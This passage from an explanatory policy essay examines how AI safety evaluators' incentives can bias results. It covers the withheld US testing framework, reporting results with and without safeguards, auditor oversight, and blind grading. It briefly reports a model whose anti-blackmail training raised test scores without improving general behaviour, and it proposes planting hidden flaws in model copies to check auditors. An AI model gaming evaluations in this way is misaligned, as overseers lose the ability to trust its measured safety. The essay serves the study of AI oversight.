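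Voluntary testing also misses companies that choose not to take part. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about three in ten plants failed to submit one in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues saw signs that especially dirty plants were among them. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and Chinese developers had not signed it.

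Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they have their own duties. The main US testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

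Brundage and colleagues observe that government evaluators often specialise in risks that match national priorities. A security mandate gives them more reason to study cyberattacks than to study teenagers who confide in chatbots. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, publishes more about its methods and findings than most governments do, but still a limited amount.

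Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover, so they have a direct interest in accuracy. US car insurers already fund the institute that checked Waymo's crash rates. But an insurer cares only about claims it might have to pay. If a chatbot's new safeguard sends fraudsters to a competitor, the insurer of the chatbot's company has no reason to track what they do there. The insurer also wouldn't bear the full cost of a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it.

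### The US government's unpublished framework

A June 2026 executive order outlined a voluntary process for the US government to test advanced models, with access up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on the resulting framework but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry worries that companies outside the briefing wouldn't know enough to volunteer.

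Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the AI testing framework. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The records include the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the group's requests, which included the legal authority for the framework and the identity of the "trusted partners" it mentions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement in September.

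Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train on any test questions the government published, and publishing some results would help attackers. Those reasons apply less to the rules about who takes part and which models qualify. Brundage and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to keep the details of an assessment private, but argue that readers can't interpret the result without knowing who did the assessment, when, why and how.

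Leaked details suggest that the framework has a gap. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but excludes open models, and it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A government that tests only closed models could see the safeguards on those models improve while misuse moves to open-weight ones.

### Results before and after safeguards

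*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers remedy selective reporting by testing two versions of each model, one that refuses nothing and one with the safeguards users will encounter.

Either result can mislead without the other. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 10 percent of dangerous chemistry questions. Perhaps it can answer only 10 percent of them and refuses none, or perhaps it can answer 70 percent and refuses six times out of seven. The second model becomes much more dangerous if someone steals it or finds a way around the refusals. Bowen and colleagues distinguish four cases:

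| | With safeguards, it refuses | With safeguards, it complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, it lacks dangerous abilities** | Probably safe to release, even for download | Probably safe for now, but more capable successors will need better safeguards |
| **Without safeguards, it has dangerous abilities** | Possibly safe on the company's own servers, if nobody can steal or retrain it | Not ready for release in any form |

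In a demonstration, the researchers compared four models of the time. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their summary of the work, reports that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 percent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. When they rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. The two models would have seemed equally risky on a test of knowledge alone.

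Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found that developers rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1, but Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, and Anthropic reported only on a "low-refusal" version of Claude, without saying how often it refused. Government and other outside evaluators mostly saw models with safeguards on.

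Publishing both results would make it harder for a company to choose the more flattering one, but the company would still produce them. A developer that wants credit for a safeguard benefits if the original model looks dangerous, while one that wants to release a model for download benefits if it looks harmless. The version labelled unsafeguarded may also keep some restrictions. Some models that Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. Bowen and colleagues therefore want government institutes to test the unsafeguarded versions themselves, under strict security.

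### Audits, an overseer and pooled funding

Brundage and colleagues propose a profession of AI auditors with access to companies' confidential records. A separate body would accredit the auditors, inspect their work and disqualify bad ones. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. They also want standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop for the easiest terms, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

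AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluators, requires that their payment not depend on the result and that they disclose conflicts of interest. Evaluators may still favor a company in the hope of being hired again. Auditors in other fields often consider it unsafe to earn more than 10 or 15 percent of their annual fees from one client. An auditor that specializes in AI might be unable to stay under that limit because there are so few leading AI companies.

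Pooled funding would address the problem more directly. The money could come from insurers, a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or businesses that use AI in high-risk work. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among these because there is little evidence on which works best, and they urge more research. Even a levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of revenue would raise $100 million, more than the British institute's annual budget.

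Some of the best evidence for such a pool comes from Gujarat, but the pool there was combined with random assignment and rechecks, which are both harder to arrange for AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models, and they specialise, so random assignment might send a biologist to test for deception. Learning how a company works also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex industries.

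Rechecks deter cheating less when each auditor does few audits. If each report has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, an auditor who files $n$ false reports escapes every recheck with probability $0.8^n$, which is 11 percent for ten reports and 51 percent for three. An AI auditor with three clients a year would need to be rechecked much more often for the same deterrent effect.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is also difficult because no instrument measures an AI model's true rate of misconduct. An overseer could instead train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model, give the copy to the auditor along with the real models, and see whether the auditor reports the flaw. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that recommends contracts based on this kind of test. A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, so finding it would be weak evidence of the auditor's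 skill, but missing it would be informative.

### The case for self-testing

Developers can argue that they are best placed to test their own models. They know how they trained a model, can examine its internal workings and can compare versions that outsiders never see. Their own tests have also exposed serious faults. Anthropic, for example, published evidence that one of its methods for preventing blackmail improved the model's test score without improving how it behaved more generally.

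That is a strong reason to keep developers involved but a weaker reason to rely on them, because readers can't tell from published failures how many others a company kept to itself. Much of the developers' advantage also comes from access, which they could share.

Outside evaluators have incentives too, and some gain from finding harm. The table lists plausible motives for each kind of evaluator, without implying that any particular evaluator has acted on them.

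| Evaluator | Why it might find too little harm | Why it might find too much |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | The company wants to release the product | A dramatic finding can make the model seem powerful |
| Contracted evaluator | It wants the next contract and early access | Alarming results attract attention and grants |
| Government institute | Its government wants domestic companies to succeed | A security threat justifies a larger budget |
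| Insurer | It wants to sell policies | A higher estimate justifies higher premiums |
| Campaign group | Its allies may support the policy under review | Donors and journalists respond to harm |
| Seller of safety tools | Its own product should appear to work | Worried customers buy more protection |

Proposals for auditing deserve the same scrutiny. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate models, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurers took a larger role. The paper's argument may still be right, but these contributors have a stake in it.

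### Safeguards that work for every evaluator

Pooled funding removes a developer's financial power over an auditor, but it doesn't change a campaigner's desire for publicity or a ministry's desire to help its industry. Paying evaluators for each fault they find would bias them towards reporting faults instead of overlooking them. All evaluators can disclose their conflicts of interest, but readers must still guess how much to discount the findings.

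Other measures guard against bias whichever result an evaluator prefers, so no one has to decide in advance who is biased or in which direction. Before seeing any results, an evaluator can publish the test plan, including what will count as harm, and commit to releasing the findings by a fixed date. Graders can score a model's answers without knowing which company made the model or whether the safeguard was on. A second team that the evaluator did not choose can repeat a random sample of the work.

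Blind grading costs little, and a campaign group can do it as easily as OpenAI can. Repeating tests is harder, because the second team needs access to the same version of the model, and companies often change or withdraw models. A developer could keep old versions available for a year to teams that want to repeat the tests. The promise to publish also needs to be legally binding, because it is worthless if the contract lets the developer veto the report.

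Rechecks can recreate the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model if the second team repeats only the planned tests, because evaluators then have an incentive to perfect those tests and neglect everything else. The colleges that did the rechecks in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, so they would not have noticed if a plant had switched to a chemical that wasn't on the list. The second team should therefore spend some of its time, on fixed pay, looking for harms the plan doesn't cover.
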